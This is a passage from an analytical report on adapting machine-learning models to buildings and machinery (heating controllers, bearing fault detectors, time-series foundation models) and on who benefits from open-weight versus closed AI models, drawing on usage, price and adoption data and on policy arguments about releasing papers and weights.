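*Deep Reinforcement Learning for Heat Pump and Underfloor Heating Control* (2026) reports an encouraging case in which researchers trained a controller in a detailed simulation, or digital twin, of a house and then ran it in the real house without further training. The controller produced fairly steady heating, although the simulation had not accurately reproduced the warmth from sunlight. But the controller was transferred only from a simulation of a house to that same house, and someone had to build the simulation first.

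In *From Data to Valves*, Ali, Rehman and colleagues (2026) first built a simulator from the operating records of hotels, then abandoned it. In those records, cooling valves were open when rooms were hot, and on some equipment the simulator reproduced this link without learning that an open valve cools the room. On 26 of 45 units, energy use fell in the simulator as the valve opened, although the two rose together in the records. The cause was much the same as at Trane's sites, where the old controller's usual pattern of operation had hidden the effects of its actions.

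Their replacement learns on a small computer in each hotel. One part, which forecasts temperatures, starts from random weights. The team fed it 18 months of one hotel's records in order, to simulate live data. For the main air-handling units, its average error was 2.44 °C after about two days, 1.04 °C after two weeks and 0.71 °C after three and a half months. With better settings and a warm start, the error fell to 0.37 °C. So a small forecaster can quickly learn to predict a building's temperatures, and there would be little point in sharing trained weights from another hotel.

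The part that chooses valve positions is further from being ready for use. It has run on 104 units, but only in shadow mode, the equivalent of a hospital's silent trial. Ali and colleagues say they have not shown any savings. They estimate that a live trial would need about four weeks to measure a 10 per cent saving to within half its size, and about four months to do the same for a 5 per cent saving.

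### Moving a fault detector to another machine

Machine monitoring is safer to experiment with, since a wrong prediction doesn't open a valve. A common task is to find damaged bearings, the parts that let a shaft turn smoothly. When a ball rolls over a crack in the outer ring, it makes a small knock that a vibration sensor can pick up. For a simple ball bearing,

knocks per second = (number of balls / 2) × turns per second × (1 − ball diameter / bearing diameter)

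If a bearing has 9 balls and turns 30 times a second, and each ball is a fifth as wide as the bearing (measured between the centres of opposite balls), a crack makes 108 knocks a second. With 12 balls, it makes 144. The size of the signal also depends on the load, the position of the sensor and the metal between the sensor and the bearing. A network trained to detect cracked bearings on one machine may therefore fail to detect them on another.

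Published accuracy figures often hide this. In *Towards a more realistic evaluation of machine learning models*, Vieira, Bauler and colleagues (2025) point out that many studies put recordings of the same bearing in both the training and the test data. The network can then identify the fault by recognising the bearing, much as a pathology model can recognise a hospital. An earlier review found that 40 of 41 studies using the field's most popular dataset had a design open to this problem. When researchers separated the training and test recordings more strictly, accuracy fell from nearly 100 per cent to around 40 to 60 per cent. Vieira and colleagues also found that the number of different bearings in the training data has a large effect, so recordings of many bearings are much more useful than a thousand recordings of three.

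Zou, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *A Time-Frequency-Condition Multimodal Fusion Foundation Model for Universal Rotating-Machinery Fault Diagnosis*, tried to build one model for all bearings. They gave it the vibration signal and the bearing's dimensions, speed and load. The model was right 99.4 per cent of the time when trained and tested on a mixture of ten public datasets. They then left out one dataset at a time, trained on the other nine and tested on the missing one. Finally, they fine-tuned the model on three or five examples of each fault, taken at up to two or three combinations of speed and load. The table shows six of the ten datasets.

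| Dataset left out | Healthy or faulty, unchanged | Type of fault, unchanged | With 3 examples | With 5 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XJTU | 68% | 20% | 79% | 96% |
| HUST | 76% | 28% | 47% | 57% |
| PU | 63% | 41% | 59% | 82% |
| IMS | 69% | 44% | 68% | 75% |
| MFPT | 72% | 48% | 84% | 100% |
| SQV | 86% | 63% | 72% | 99% |

Used unchanged, the model identified the fault correctly less than half the time on every dataset except SQV, whose bearings and speed resembled some in the training data. It scored better at telling healthy from faulty machines, although a model that called every machine faulty would also score well on a dataset with few healthy recordings.

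A few local examples often improved results greatly. The improvement was much smaller for HUST, which covers many combinations of speed and load, because the examples came from only three of them. In a separate test, Zou and colleagues trained the model on all but one of the HUST speeds. It scored 88 per cent when the missing speed was the lowest and 63 per cent when it was the highest, so a plant should collect examples at its highest speeds and loads.

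These examples may be hard to get. Researchers can easily make five recordings of each fault on a test rig by damaging the bearings on purpose, but a well-maintained factory may never have recorded some of the faults.

*FreqCondNorm* (Raounak, L'Herminé and Zeng, 2026) reports a similar test with a smaller model. With its weights unchanged, the model identified faults correctly 82.1 per cent of the time on one unseen bearing dataset, 24.7 per cent on another and 9.9 per cent on a gearbox dataset. The first figure is less reliable because that dataset has only 117 labelled examples. A simple classifier trained on the model's output with gearbox labels reached only 12.1 per cent, while a small network trained from scratch on the gearbox data reached 99.3 per cent. Evidently, the gearbox faults were easy to learn, and the model trained on other machines had discarded the information needed to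 tell them apart.

### Do general-purpose time-series models do better?

A time series is any quantity recorded repeatedly, such as a temperature every minute. Several developers have trained large models, including MOMENT, Amazon's Chronos and Google's TimesFM, on time series from many fields and released the weights. An engineer can download one of these models and apply it to data from a pump the same day.

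*Do Time-Series Foundation Models Pay Off for Industrial Monitoring?* (Wen and Chen, 2026) compares foundation models with small models trained on local data. In recognising the last 30 cycles before failure in simulated jet engines, a tiny network trained on 512 short stretches of normal operation had an AUROC of 0.96, while MOMENT, a foundation model used unchanged, had 0.73. In detecting factory pump faults by sound, a standard statistical method trained on 160 normal recordings had an AUROC of 0.69, while MOMENT had 0.55, barely better than guessing. Neither small model needed examples of faults for training.

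The general models did better at forecasting. TimesFM predicted the next hour's electricity use in 12 sets of meter readings more accurately than every alternative, including models trained on those meters. This makes sense because a forecaster receives the last 48 hours of local readings each time it runs, and these contain much of the information it needs about the building. Better forecasts hardly improved fault detection, though. When Wen and Chen inserted artificial faults, TimesFM had an AUROC of 0.72, compared with 0.70 for the best locally trained model.

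Results on industrial machines are middling too. *FactoryBench* (2026) tested Chronos and TimesFM on forecasting questions about such machines, and they scored between 47 and 56 on a scale from 0 (guessing) to 100 (perfect).

Wen and Chen did not fine-tune any of these models, and fine-tuning might have changed their results. Raounak and colleagues did fine-tune models, using a well-known bearing dataset. MOMENT reached 81.8 per cent and NuTime, another general model, 94.7 per cent, against 92.8 per cent for a small network trained from scratch. Their own model, pre-trained on machine data, reached 99.2 per cent. But with only 5 or 10 per cent of the labels, when pre-training is supposed to help most, the small network did slightly better than their model, so a factory with few labels can't assume that pre-training will help.

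On this evidence, open-weight time-series models are worth trying for forecasts of energy use or demand. For fault detection, it makes sense for a factory with a few hundred recordings of normal operation to train its own small model first. In Wen and Chen's test, the small network took up 14 kilobytes and MOMENT took up 138 megabytes, so the small one could also run on a cheap device attached to the machine.

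### Choosing between four ways of adapting

An operator can use a model unchanged, recalibrate it, fine-tune it, or train a new one using the published method. Recalibrating corrects the model's output without changing its weights, for example by moving an alarm threshold.

| | Local data | Skill | Main risk | Sign of a wrong choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Use unchanged | Enough for a fair test | Running the model and scoring its answers | Confident errors in unfamiliar conditions | A simple rule, such as "same as this hour yesterday", does as well |
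| Recalibrate | Ordinary readings over the full range of conditions | Basic statistics | A good average that hides large errors | Errors still rise or fall with temperature, speed or load |
| Fine-tune | A few labelled examples of each outcome in each condition | Machine learning | Memorising the machines in the sample | Poor results on a machine left out, or a small new model does as well |
| Retrain by the method | Hundreds of normal recordings for an alarm; weeks or months of varied settings for a controller | Machine learning and close knowledge of the plant | Months of work, and learning the old controller's habits | Predictions hardly change when engineers vary a control |

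Recalibration works well for alarms. Wen and Chen set their thresholds so that 5 per cent of normal training readings would trigger an alarm. For a machine that sends a reading every ten minutes, or 144 a day, staff would get about seven false alarms daily. If they raise the threshold until only one normal reading in a thousand exceeds it, they will get about one a week. To set that threshold reliably, they need several thousand normal readings but no examples of faults. As with the sepsis alerts, a higher threshold also misses more real cases, and it can't fix a model like MOMENT, which ranked the pumps almost at random.

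Recalibrating a model at only one temperature can leave it wrong at others. For a 25 °C day, the frozen-food plant's model predicts 80 megawatt-hours, but the bakery uses 115. If the bakery's engineers added 35 to every prediction, the model would be exactly right at 25 °C, but on a 5 °C day it would predict 75 and the bakery would use 99. An engineer who checked the correction only in summer would miss this error. The error grows as the temperature falls, which means the slope is wrong too, so the bakery has to refit both the slope and the constant.

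Fine-tuning makes most sense when a plant needs to know the type of fault and has some examples of each. Its engineers should test the fine-tuned model on machines, or at least bearings, that were left out of the training data entirely. Holding back random recordings instead would repeat the mistake that Vieira and colleagues found. The engineers should also train a small model from scratch on the same examples. If the small model does as well, the plant doesn't need to maintain a large one.

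For a controller that runs a whole cooling plant, retraining by the published method is the only one of the four options for which the work described here reports measured savings in real buildings. It is also the most demanding option, and not every firm can afford it. A controller that does less may be enough. *From PID to Reinforcement Learning in Building HVAC Control* (Damavandi, Papurello and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes systems that replace the existing controller from those that only tune it or choose its targets. If a system can only change a thermostat's target within a comfortable range, the existing equipment still handles the valves and pumps, and a mistake is less likely to do damage.

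Any learned controller should take over in stages. *LC-Opt* (2025), which simulates the liquid cooling of the Frontier supercomputer, sets out a sensible order: simulation, a small physical test rig, shadow mode in a real data centre, and then gradual use. Shadow mode can reveal dangerous or foolish choices, but it can't measure savings, because the plant never carries out those choices. To measure them, the operator needs a live comparison like Trane's alternating days. By then, the operator should also have safeguards like those Gamble and Gao describe at Google, where the local control system checked every instruction against its own limits and staff could return to the old rules at any time.

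A choice that was right at first can also become wrong. At one site in the 2022 study, the readings jumped when someone recalibrated the chillers' temperature sensors. A controller that retrains every day can adjust to such a change. A model with fixed weights will treat it as a change in the water's temperature, so maintenance staff need to tell whoever looks after the model when they recalibrate a sensor.

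## Judging who benefits from access

When an industrial plant adapts a model to its own pumps, the plant may benefit, and so may the model's developer, the company that rents out the chips and the plant's customers. Companies that claim to have "democratised AI" seldom specify who gains what. Seger, Ovadya and colleagues (2023), in *Democratising AI*, found that people used the phrase for four goals: spreading the use of AI, its development, its profits, and control over decisions about it (governance).

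### What papers, weights and hosted access can each widen

The table gives a measurable sign of progress towards each goal and a judgement of how much each kind of sharing helps.

| | Sign of progress | Paper | Weights | Hosted access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Use | More people and firms use AI regularly | Little, until someone builds the system | Some, mostly through cheaper hosts | Most |
| Development | More teams make models that others build on | Helps teams with data and computing power | Helps many more people, who start from a finished model | Little, beyond any fine-tuning the host allows |
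| Profits | Revenue and savings reach more firms and countries | Helps rival developers | Helps customers and hosts | Most income stays with the developer |
| Governance | People outside the company can change its decisions | No effect | Moves control from the developer to each user | Leaves control with the host and its government |

Papers and weights are often more useful together. Google researchers described a way to make an image generator depict a chosen subject, but withheld the code because people might use it to mislead others. Within 11 days, one person had rebuilt the method on Stable Diffusion, an image model with open weights, and published the result. The paper would have been much less useful to that person without a model that another company had already released.

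An AI company's profits can be shared even if it releases nothing. Seger and colleagues discuss taxes and a proposed "windfall clause", under which a company would promise to give away part of its profits in any year when they passed a very high level, such as 1 per cent of the world's economic output.

Governance is the goal people most often confuse with the others. Emad Mostaque, then head of Stability AI, defended the release of Stable Diffusion's weights by arguing that no unelected body should control such a powerful technology. He did not say who should decide on such a release, and his company had made the decision itself. Customers who rely on hosted access can lose it through someone else's decision. *Open models match closed AI, but deployment remains real hurdle* (Shrivastava, 2026) reports that in June 2026 a US export-control order made Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Mythos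 5 unavailable for about 20 days. Anthropic's customers could do nothing about it. A company with downloaded weights could have kept working, but it would have had no more say in the government's decision than they did.

Seger and colleagues give governance priority over the other three goals because the public might reasonably want to restrict some AI systems, as it restricts some medicines. They suggest using the term "broad accessibility" when people mean only that more users can get a model, which would prevent a good deal of confusion. But their preferred governance methods, such as citizens' assemblies, take months to organise, and some developers release a new version every few months.

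### A fifth of the tokens and 4 per cent of the revenue

The most detailed evidence on use and profits comes from OpenRouter, a service that passes programmers' requests on to dozens of hosts. Nagle and Yue (2025), in *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy*, recorded how many tokens each model handled on OpenRouter each day from May to September 2025. To estimate each model's revenue, they multiplied its tokens by the lowest price any host charged for it. They counted a model as open if its weights were available.

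On average, open models handled 20.67 per cent of the tokens but earned only 4.18 per cent of the revenue. Price explains almost all of the difference. Weighted by use, open models cost 15.66 per cent as much as closed ones, which would give

revenue share = (0.2067 × 0.1566) / (0.2067 × 0.1566 + 0.7933) = 3.9%

Over the summer, the average price of a million input tokens was $0.23 for open models and $1.86 for closed ones. Nagle and Yue attribute the gap mainly to competition. Sixteen companies hosted DeepSeek-V3, while only OpenAI and its partner Microsoft offered GPT-5. Closed models may also be larger and cost more to run, but their developers don't publish the figures needed to check.

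A customer who moved from an average closed model to an average open one would save $1.63 per million input tokens. Customers who could switch therefore stood to gain the most from open weights, but many didn't switch. For example, customers used OpenAI's GPT-4.1 far more than Alibaba's Qwen3 235B, although GPT-4.1 cost $2.00 per million tokens and Qwen3 235B cost $0.18. Qwen3 235B also scored higher on tests of science (75 per cent against 67) and coding (52 against 46).

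Nagle and Yue calculated that spending would fall by about 70.6 per cent if every customer switched to an open model whenever one was both cheaper and better on a benchmark. In an estimated $35.1 billion market, that would save $24.8 billion a year. They also estimated that existing users of open models would pay only $350 million to $1.23 billion more if they had to use the cheapest closed model of equal quality. By this measure, customers were getting at most a twentieth of the possible savings.

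Nagle and Yue present the $24.8 billion as the value customers implicitly place on everything that price and test scores leave out, so it is not a measure of wasted money. Their calculation treats two models as interchangeable if they score about the same, but a customer may also care about reliability, the cost of rewriting software or whether the model is Chinese. They also had to scale the figure up from OpenRouter, which handled just under 1 per cent of the market. The software organisation Mozilla gave the same figure in its July 2026 report on open source AI, evidently repeating their estimate.

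OpenRouter has no record of models that companies run on their own machines, and Nagle and Yue left out fine-tuned models. A hospital that runs its own adapted copy of a model would not appear in these figures, although it may benefit more from open weights than anyone they include.

The figures are also out of date. Open models handled nearly a third of OpenRouter's tokens by late 2025, and by June 2026 the five models with the most tokens were all open, as Shrivastava reports. In a later snapshot, *The Thriving Ecosystem of Open Models*, by the investor Tunguz, puts their share at 69.1 per cent. Mozilla still announced that open models had a third of usage and 4 per cent of revenue, combining a usage figure from late 2025 with a revenue figure from several months earlier. At the old relative prices, open models would earn about 7 per cent of revenue if they handled a third of the tokens,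 and about 26 per cent if they handled 69.1 per cent. Their real share of revenue could be higher still, because Kimi K3 costs nearly as much as some closed models.

More tokens don't necessarily mean more users. A coding agent can use millions of tokens on one job, while a person asking a question may need a few hundred. Shrivastava reports that closed models still led in the number of requests, with 28.7 per cent going to Google and about 20 per cent to Anthropic and OpenAI together. Finding out whether AI has reached more people would require a count of people, which neither measure provides.

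### Which firms and countries use AI

Official statistics count the firms that use AI, but they don't distinguish open models from closed ones. Eurostat, the European Union's statistics office, asks firms with at least ten employees whether they use any of several kinds of AI. In 2025 about 17 per cent of small firms did, compared with 30 per cent of medium-sized firms and 55 per cent of large ones. In the 2024 survey, roughly one in ten manufacturers used AI, while almost half of firms in information and communication, which includes software and media companies, did. Free model weights had been available for years by then, so price can't have been the only obstacle. Firms that had considered AI and decided against it most often gave lack of expertise as a reason.

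In May 2026 the research company SlashData and Mozilla surveyed 1,494 developers who were adding AI to their applications. SlashData's *Open models lead developer adoption at 79%* reports that 79 per cent of them used open models and 71 per cent used closed ones, with half using both. But only 51 per cent of those who used open models had them in production, meaning in a finished product or service, against 63 per cent for closed models. This is how the rates varied with the size of the company:

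| | Small firms (2 to 50 employees) | Large firms (over 1,000 employees) |
|---|---|---|
| Open models in production | 53% | 57% |
| Closed models in production | 54% | 73% |

SlashData concludes that companies can't overcome the difficulties of open models just by spending more, since large firms do little better with them than small ones. But in the same survey, developers at small firms got open models into production almost as often as closed ones, so those firms had little to lose by choosing the cheaper option. The survey covers only firms that already have a developer working on AI, so it leaves out businesses without one, such as most bakeries.

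Differences between countries are at least as large. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) estimates that over half the population uses AI in some countries, but probably under 10 per cent does in much of Africa, Asia and Latin America.

Developers have become more varied than this suggests. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025), by Shayne Longpre and colleagues, analysed 2.2 billion downloads of 851,000 models from Hugging Face. Google, Meta and OpenAI had lost much of their early share to Chinese companies, community groups and individuals. In the year to August 2025, Chinese developers' models accounted for about 17 per cent of downloads, slightly more than those of American companies. Many of the newer developers compress or adapt other people's models and have never trained a large one.

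Chinese open models' share of use also grew. ARY News' *Chinese open-source AI models capture nearly 30% of global usage* (2025) reports that they rose from 1.2 per cent of OpenRouter's tokens in late 2024 to nearly 30 per cent in some later periods, with a weekly average of 13 per cent for 2025. The figures come from *State of AI* (Aubakirova and Midha, 2025), a study of 100 trillion tokens published by Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that has invested in OpenRouter.

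Open Source Initiative's *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness* (2026) cites Hugging Face's own figure that about 200 models, or 0.01 per cent of the total, still account for nearly half of downloads. Download counts are only a rough guide to influence, because an automated test may download the same small model thousands of times, while a host can download Kimi K3 once and serve it to a million people.

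### Does openness mainly serve large companies?

In *Why 'open' AI systems are actually closed, and why this matters* (2024), David Widder, Meredith Whittaker and Sarah Myers West argue that releasing a model does little to spread power over AI. They accept that openness lets people inspect, reuse and extend a system. But building a competitive one also takes huge amounts of computing power, data and human labour to prepare the data, and a few companies control most of these. Those companies also have the cloud services and customers through which a product reaches the market. Meta and Google also created PyTorch and TensorFlow, the standard tools for training models, and can easily use work that outsiders do with them. A small firm may therefore improve an open model without charge but still have to rent computers from a company that profits from the improvement.

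Others have asked why companies give away such expensive models. Jamison and Yu (2026), in *Competing for the Future of AI*, fitted an economic model to data from Hugging Face and estimated that the short-term benefits of openness were less than half of its immediate costs. Developers must therefore expect to gain later. Foster (2025), in *Openness in AI and downstream governance*, calls this "strategic market openness" and compares it to outsourcing, because other firms turn the model into products. If those products depend on one developer's models, that developer may gain considerable influence over the firms that make them.

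Foster also gives one of the better replies, which is that even a partly open model can cut other firms' costs, build their skills and help them catch up, whatever the developer's motives. Nagle and Yue's price data support his point about costs. When 16 companies host the same model, none can charge much more than the others, and a customer can move to another host without changing models.

Longpre and colleagues' results also weaken the claim that openness only strengthens companies already on top. Meta's Llama helped make open weights popular, but Chinese companies later took much of Meta's share of downloads. However, some of the new leaders are also very large, including Alibaba, which sells cloud computing as Google and Microsoft do.

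The concentration argument is strongest for pre-training. Groups that build a large model without a rich parent company have usually needed a sponsor. More than 1,000 volunteers worked on BLOOM, but the French government funded it, and OpenFold relied on drug companies and donated computing. The argument is much weaker for use and adaptation, because a person with one graphics card can fine-tune a model that cost millions to train. That person still depends on the next free release, as Widder, Whittaker and West would point out. If developers stop publishing weights, users can keep the models they have, but these will gradually fall behind newer ones.

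### Dean Ball's argument about investment

Widder, Whittaker and West worry that open models leave the leading companies too strong. Dean Ball, who helped write the Trump administration's AI action plan and now leads OpenAI's strategic futures team, has the opposite concern. On 17 July 2026, just after Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3, he published a post calling open-weight models "inherently decelerationist" because they "deter further AI capex", meaning spending on data centres and other equipment (copied in full by a critic, onusoz, 2026). Ball thinks that if most models were open, governments might end up paying for AI as a public service, which he calls "full AI communism" and considers a dystopia.

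Chizhik (2026) reports in *The Cheap Model That Is Hampering AI Development* that Ball later distinguished between adoption and development. Ball thinks open models spread existing abilities about as fast as closed models do, but slow the creation of new abilities, because few investors will pay billions for a model that a free one will soon match.

He had described the financial side in June, in a passage quoted by Willison (2026). A developer has only a few months after a release before competitors catch up and profit margins shrink. Nagle and Yue's data can show how much this might matter. Open models took an average of 27 weeks to match the best closed model on a test of hard science questions in early 2024, but only 13 weeks in early 2025. Suppose a developer has to recover $1 billion during its lead:

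profit needed per week = cost of the model / weeks of lead

The developer needs $37 million a week if its lead is 27 weeks, and $77 million a week if its lead is 13 weeks. Either the market has to grow quickly enough to make up for the shorter lead, or the developer has to spend less on its next model.

Developers of closed models can keep customers after an open model catches up. In the same data, closed models kept about 80 per cent of use even though some open models were cheaper and scored higher, so their developers had longer than the 13 weeks to earn the money back. Companies also seemed willing to keep spending after DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025. Nagle and Yue cite an estimate of $520 billion for AI infrastructure that year. Ball's argument could still be right, because investment might have been even higher without open models, and open models have taken a much larger share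 of use since then.

Lambert agrees with Ball that strong open models reduce the leading companies' profits and the amount investors will give them. He thinks this is good for society because more businesses can afford AI and build specialised systems with it, no one company has as much power, and people have more time to deal with dangerous new capabilities. In an earlier essay in his newsletter, Interconnects, he predicted that OpenAI and Anthropic would become enormously valuable anyway. He expected the businesses around open models to earn more in total, but with those earnings divided among many firms.

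Neil Chilson, who once worked at the US Federal Trade Commission, objected that Ball was measuring progress only by the development of new models, when using AI to solve practical problems is progress too. Chizhik writes that Ball accepted this for the short term but kept his view about the long term. A hospital choosing a model this year has good reason to side with Chilson, but a government planning for the next decade has more reason to ask who will pay for the models of 2030.

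Artzi (2026) explains in *Open models, narrow interests, hard questions* why the example of open-source software doesn't settle that question. Volunteers and companies give their time to such software, but training a model also takes a lot of hardware and electricity. Some of the money might come from large companies that give models away to support another business, as Google does with its Android phone software. In *On Kimi K3*, Zvi considers this a reasonable objection to Ball but doubts that such funding would cover current levels of AI spending.

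Moonshot AI shows another way to earn money from an open model. Three days after introducing Kimi K3, it stopped taking new subscriptions because it had run out of computing capacity. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution points out in Scientific American's *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race* that once the weights were out, other companies could serve the model on their own machines while Moonshot went on selling access. The licence terms for large hosts could also let Moonshot claim part of their income.

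### Where the profit goes

If open weights reduce developers' profits, somebody else must get the money. Dubach (2026), in *I Tried Kimi K3 Inside Claude Code*, suggests that it may go to companies that make applications and to suppliers of chips, power and hosting. This is plausible, because every host of an open model must pay for computing, but no host can charge much extra for weights that its competitors also have.

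At the 2025 prices, most of what the developer lost stayed with customers as lower bills rather than going to computing suppliers. Suppliers gain overall if lower prices lead people to use many more tokens, but they could lose if customers run the same number of requests on smaller models.

Bond yields offer weak evidence of what investors expect from open and closed models. Björkegren's *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2026) looked at US government bonds in the three weeks before and after the release of 23 open models and 24 closed ones. Long-term yields typically fell by about 0.1 percentage points around closed releases and rose by about the same amount around open ones. Investors may expect different people to gain from open models, or they may expect many firms to borrow to install and adapt them. The second explanation would mean more investment by users even if developers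 invested less. With so few releases, though, other news at the time could also explain the pattern.

Nearly everyone in this argument stands to gain from one side of it. Ball works for a company that sells access to closed models. Tim Sweeney, head of the games company Epic, compared him to a taco company warning about the geopolitical risks of a new taco brand. On the other side, Microsoft's open letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) credits open-source software with giving generations of engineers a shared foundation. Willison (2026) reports in *Open letters about AI development* that 235 companies signed it, including Nvidia and Amazon. Microsoft and Amazon rent out the computers that run open models. Artzi adds that Nvidia benefits if many small developers train models, since none is big enough to design its own chips.

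OpenAI also signed, so Ball's view is not simply his employer's policy. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* names Anthropic as the most notable company missing from the list. Researchers have interests too. Artzi, who depends on open models for his academic work, also works at Google DeepMind, and Lambert used to build the Olmo models at Ai2. Nagle is affiliated with the Linux Foundation, another signatory of the letter, and his preferred estimate of the market's size came from Menlo Ventures, an investor in OpenRouter. These connections are good reason to examine the assumptions behind the $24.8 billion figure, but they don't affect the prices Nagle and Yue recorded.

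### Having a model and gaining from it

Suppose a bakery uses a free model to cut its electricity bill by £10,000 a year. If it is the only bakery in town with an engineer who can set the model up, it can keep the £10,000 as profit. If every competitor does the same, they will probably have to lower their prices, and most of the saving will go to customers. A bakery without usable records or equipment it can adjust saves nothing, even though it has the same access.

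Help from outside can matter more than the choice of model. Shrivastava reports Mozilla's finding that 67 per cent of AI projects supported by an established technology company reached production, compared with 33 per cent of those that organisations built entirely by themselves. Companies that pay for support may also have more money and easier projects, so the support probably doesn't account for the whole difference. Reaching production doesn't guarantee a benefit either. Only 5 per cent of companies' AI pilots, open or closed, produced a measurable financial gain.

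In 2025 an open model, Google's NeuralGCM, reached millions of people who never had to install or see it. It predicts the weather by combining conventional equations for air movement with neural networks for smaller processes such as cloud formation. Google published a paper on it in 2024 and released the code and weights. Farmers in India need to know when the monsoon will properly begin where they live, because they can lose their seed if they sow after the first heavy rain and a long dry spell follows.

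Researchers at the University of Chicago and the University of California, Berkeley, did much of the work to turn the model into a forecast for farmers. They tested AI weather models on past monsoons to see which could predict the local start of the rains. The final system combined NeuralGCM with an AI model from Europe's main weather forecasting centre and more than a century of Indian rainfall records. India's agriculture ministry then texted the forecasts to about 38 million farmers in 13 states, up to four weeks in advance.

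That summer was a good test because the monsoon reached southern India unusually early and then stalled for about three weeks on its way north, a pause the forecasts had predicted. The ministry arranged telephone surveys in Madhya Pradesh and Bihar, where between 31 and 52 per cent of farmers said they had changed their planting decisions, for example by preparing land or sowing at a different time. All 38 million farmers were sent messages, but many may not have read them. The surveys relied on farmers' own accounts of what they did and didn't measure whether their harvests or incomes improved.

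There is stronger evidence that a good forecast can change what farmers do. Before the national programme, Fiona Burlig and colleagues tested a different monsoon forecast in a randomised trial across 250 villages in the state of Telangana. Farmers who were told the rains would come later than they had expected planted less land, and those who got better news than expected spent more on seed and other supplies.

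This programme widened the benefits of AI far more than it widened access to a model. Seger and colleagues had anticipated something similar in drug discovery, where a few specialists could use a system and the public would benefit from the medicines. For the specialists in this case, the weights were the most convenient thing Google could have shared. If Google had shared only the paper, they would have had to train the model themselves on decades of global weather data. Hosted access alone would have meant relying on Google's permission and computers to test the model on dozens of past monsoons.

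Google's model weights did not include the Indian rainfall records or the farmers' telephone numbers. Another country could download the same model today, but its farmers would still have to guess when to sow if it had no long rainfall records, no scientists to test the forecasts and no way to contact farmers.

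## Choosing what to publish and what to release

The Indian monsoon forecasts reached farmers because the organisers knew what the farmers needed and had a way to contact them. A developer can plan a release in the same way, by deciding whom it wants to help, finding out what they need, and choosing items to share that meet that need. It can then estimate who else will benefit, choose the form and date of the release, and check afterwards who used what it shared.

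### From the intended user to the item

Suppose a company has trained a model to find wrist fractures on X-rays. "Small rural hospitals with no radiologist at night" is a more useful description of who might benefit than "medicine", which is too vague to plan around, because the company can call ten such hospitals and ask what they need. These hospitals have X-ray machines and patients, but they probably lack labelled images, engineers and permission to send patients' images elsewhere.

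A paper on training fracture detectors would barely help these hospitals. The weights would help if they came with a program that runs on an ordinary hospital computer, a suggested alarm threshold and instructions for a silent trial. If a hospital's rules let images leave the building, hosted access might suit it better, since its staff wouldn't have to maintain anything.

Other recipients lack other things:

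| | Rival laboratory | University | Small firm | Hospital or plant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paper | Can act on it at once, with its own chips, data and staff | Can check the reasoning and try the method at small scale | Useful if the method is cheap to run | Useful where every site needs its own model, as in cooling; otherwise little |
| Training code | Saves some weeks | Saves months, if it can pay for the training run | Helps with fine-tuning | Little without an engineer |
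| Training data, or a full description | Fills gaps in its own collection | Can trace what the model learned and from where | Can assemble a similar, narrower set | Can see whether its patients or machines resemble those in the data |
| Weights | A model to measure itself against or distil | Can study and alter a model it could never afford to train | Something to build a product on | Can test and run it without sending data away |
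| Hosted access | A comparison for its own models | Can test answers, though the host may change the model during the study | The cheapest way to start | Works without special machines, if data may leave the site |

When a developer publishes a paper for universities, rival laboratories read it too, and they can usually act on it sooner. Code is a little different. Cottier estimates that GPT-3's training code would have saved EleutherAI's volunteers far more time than it would have saved Meta. For the fracture model, the unintended beneficiaries would mostly be companies that sell competing software. A company that depends on sales of the model would mind that a great deal, though a non-profit developer might not mind at all.

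### Why the incentives for papers and models differ

Companies publish papers partly because their researchers want to. In *Do Scientists Pay to Be Scientists?*, Stern (2004) compared the job offers that each young biologist had received and found that firms that let scientists publish offered about 25 per cent less. A laboratory that bans publication may therefore have to pay more or lose people. But competitors can learn from published papers. In 2017, Google researchers published the transformer, the design behind nearly all of today's language models, and OpenAI built its GPT models on it.

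The philosopher Nick Bostrom analysed this trade-off in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017). He considered openness about source code, science, data, safety techniques, capabilities and goals separately. In the short term he expected more openness to be mostly good for society, since an extra copy of an idea or a program costs almost nothing. He worried about the time when very advanced AI arrives. A developer with a year's lead can spend six months making its system safer and still finish first, but one with a month's lead can't. Openness about code and science could shrink the lead. He thought openness about safety techniques and goals was good in both the short and the long term.

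A developer can therefore make different choices for different parts of the same project, for example by publishing its safety tests and keeping its training recipe private. Bostrom's list doesn't separately include trained weights, which spread a capability without explaining the science behind it. His argument about leads still applies to weights, but less directly, because a competitor that downloads a model doesn't learn how to build the next one.

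In April 2025 the Financial Times reported, from interviews with current and former researchers, that DeepMind had made it harder to publish papers. Papers on generative AI that the company considered strategic had to wait six months, and researchers needed approval from more people. Some researchers described a reluctance to publish results that made Google's Gemini models look worse than their rivals. DeepMind responded that its new rules preserved its teams' ability to publish.

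DeepMind continued to publish, but sometimes left more details out of its papers. A month later it announced AlphaEvolve, in which Gemini models repeatedly propose changes to a program and keep the ones that test well. The accompanying paper described the design and the results, but DeepMind kept the code private. An independent developer released an open version, OpenEvolve, within weeks, and the Japanese company Sakana AI released its own, ShinkaEvolve, in September. The paper's outline was enough to build these versions because anyone could use an existing language model. Leaving out the details would have delayed people much longer for a method that needs an expensive training run.

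Google also kept releasing the weights of its smaller Gemma models, which is consistent with stricter rules on papers. Free small models bring developers to Google's tools without revealing how Google trains Gemini, while a good paper on training may help OpenAI more than it helps any customer.

Companies give different reasons for releasing weights. Mark Zuckerberg wrote in 2024 that selling access to models wasn't Meta's business, and that he didn't want Meta to depend on a competitor's closed system as its apps had depended on Apple's. Commey also cites Meta's claim that customers could run its largest Llama 3.1 model for roughly half the price of GPT-4o. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, told the Chinese outlet 36Kr that secrecy gives only a temporary lead and that sharing work attracts talented people, which is the traditional argument for publishing papers. OpenAI sells access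 to its best models and has released the weights of smaller ones, which suit customers who need to keep their data on their own computers.

These reasons can stop applying. In July 2025 Zuckerberg wrote that Meta would have to be careful about what it chose to open source. A hospital that builds its service on a company's free models should ask how the company benefits from giving them away, and whether it will still benefit in two years.

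Private incentives can lead companies to share too little or too much. Commey argues that a company selling hosted access keeps its subscription income by withholding the weights, whether or not that makes anyone safer. A company that releases weights to weaken a competitor gets the commercial benefit, while strangers suffer most of the harm from any misuse. In both cases, the company's preference is poor evidence of what is best for everyone else.

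### Marginal risk and the lack of a way back

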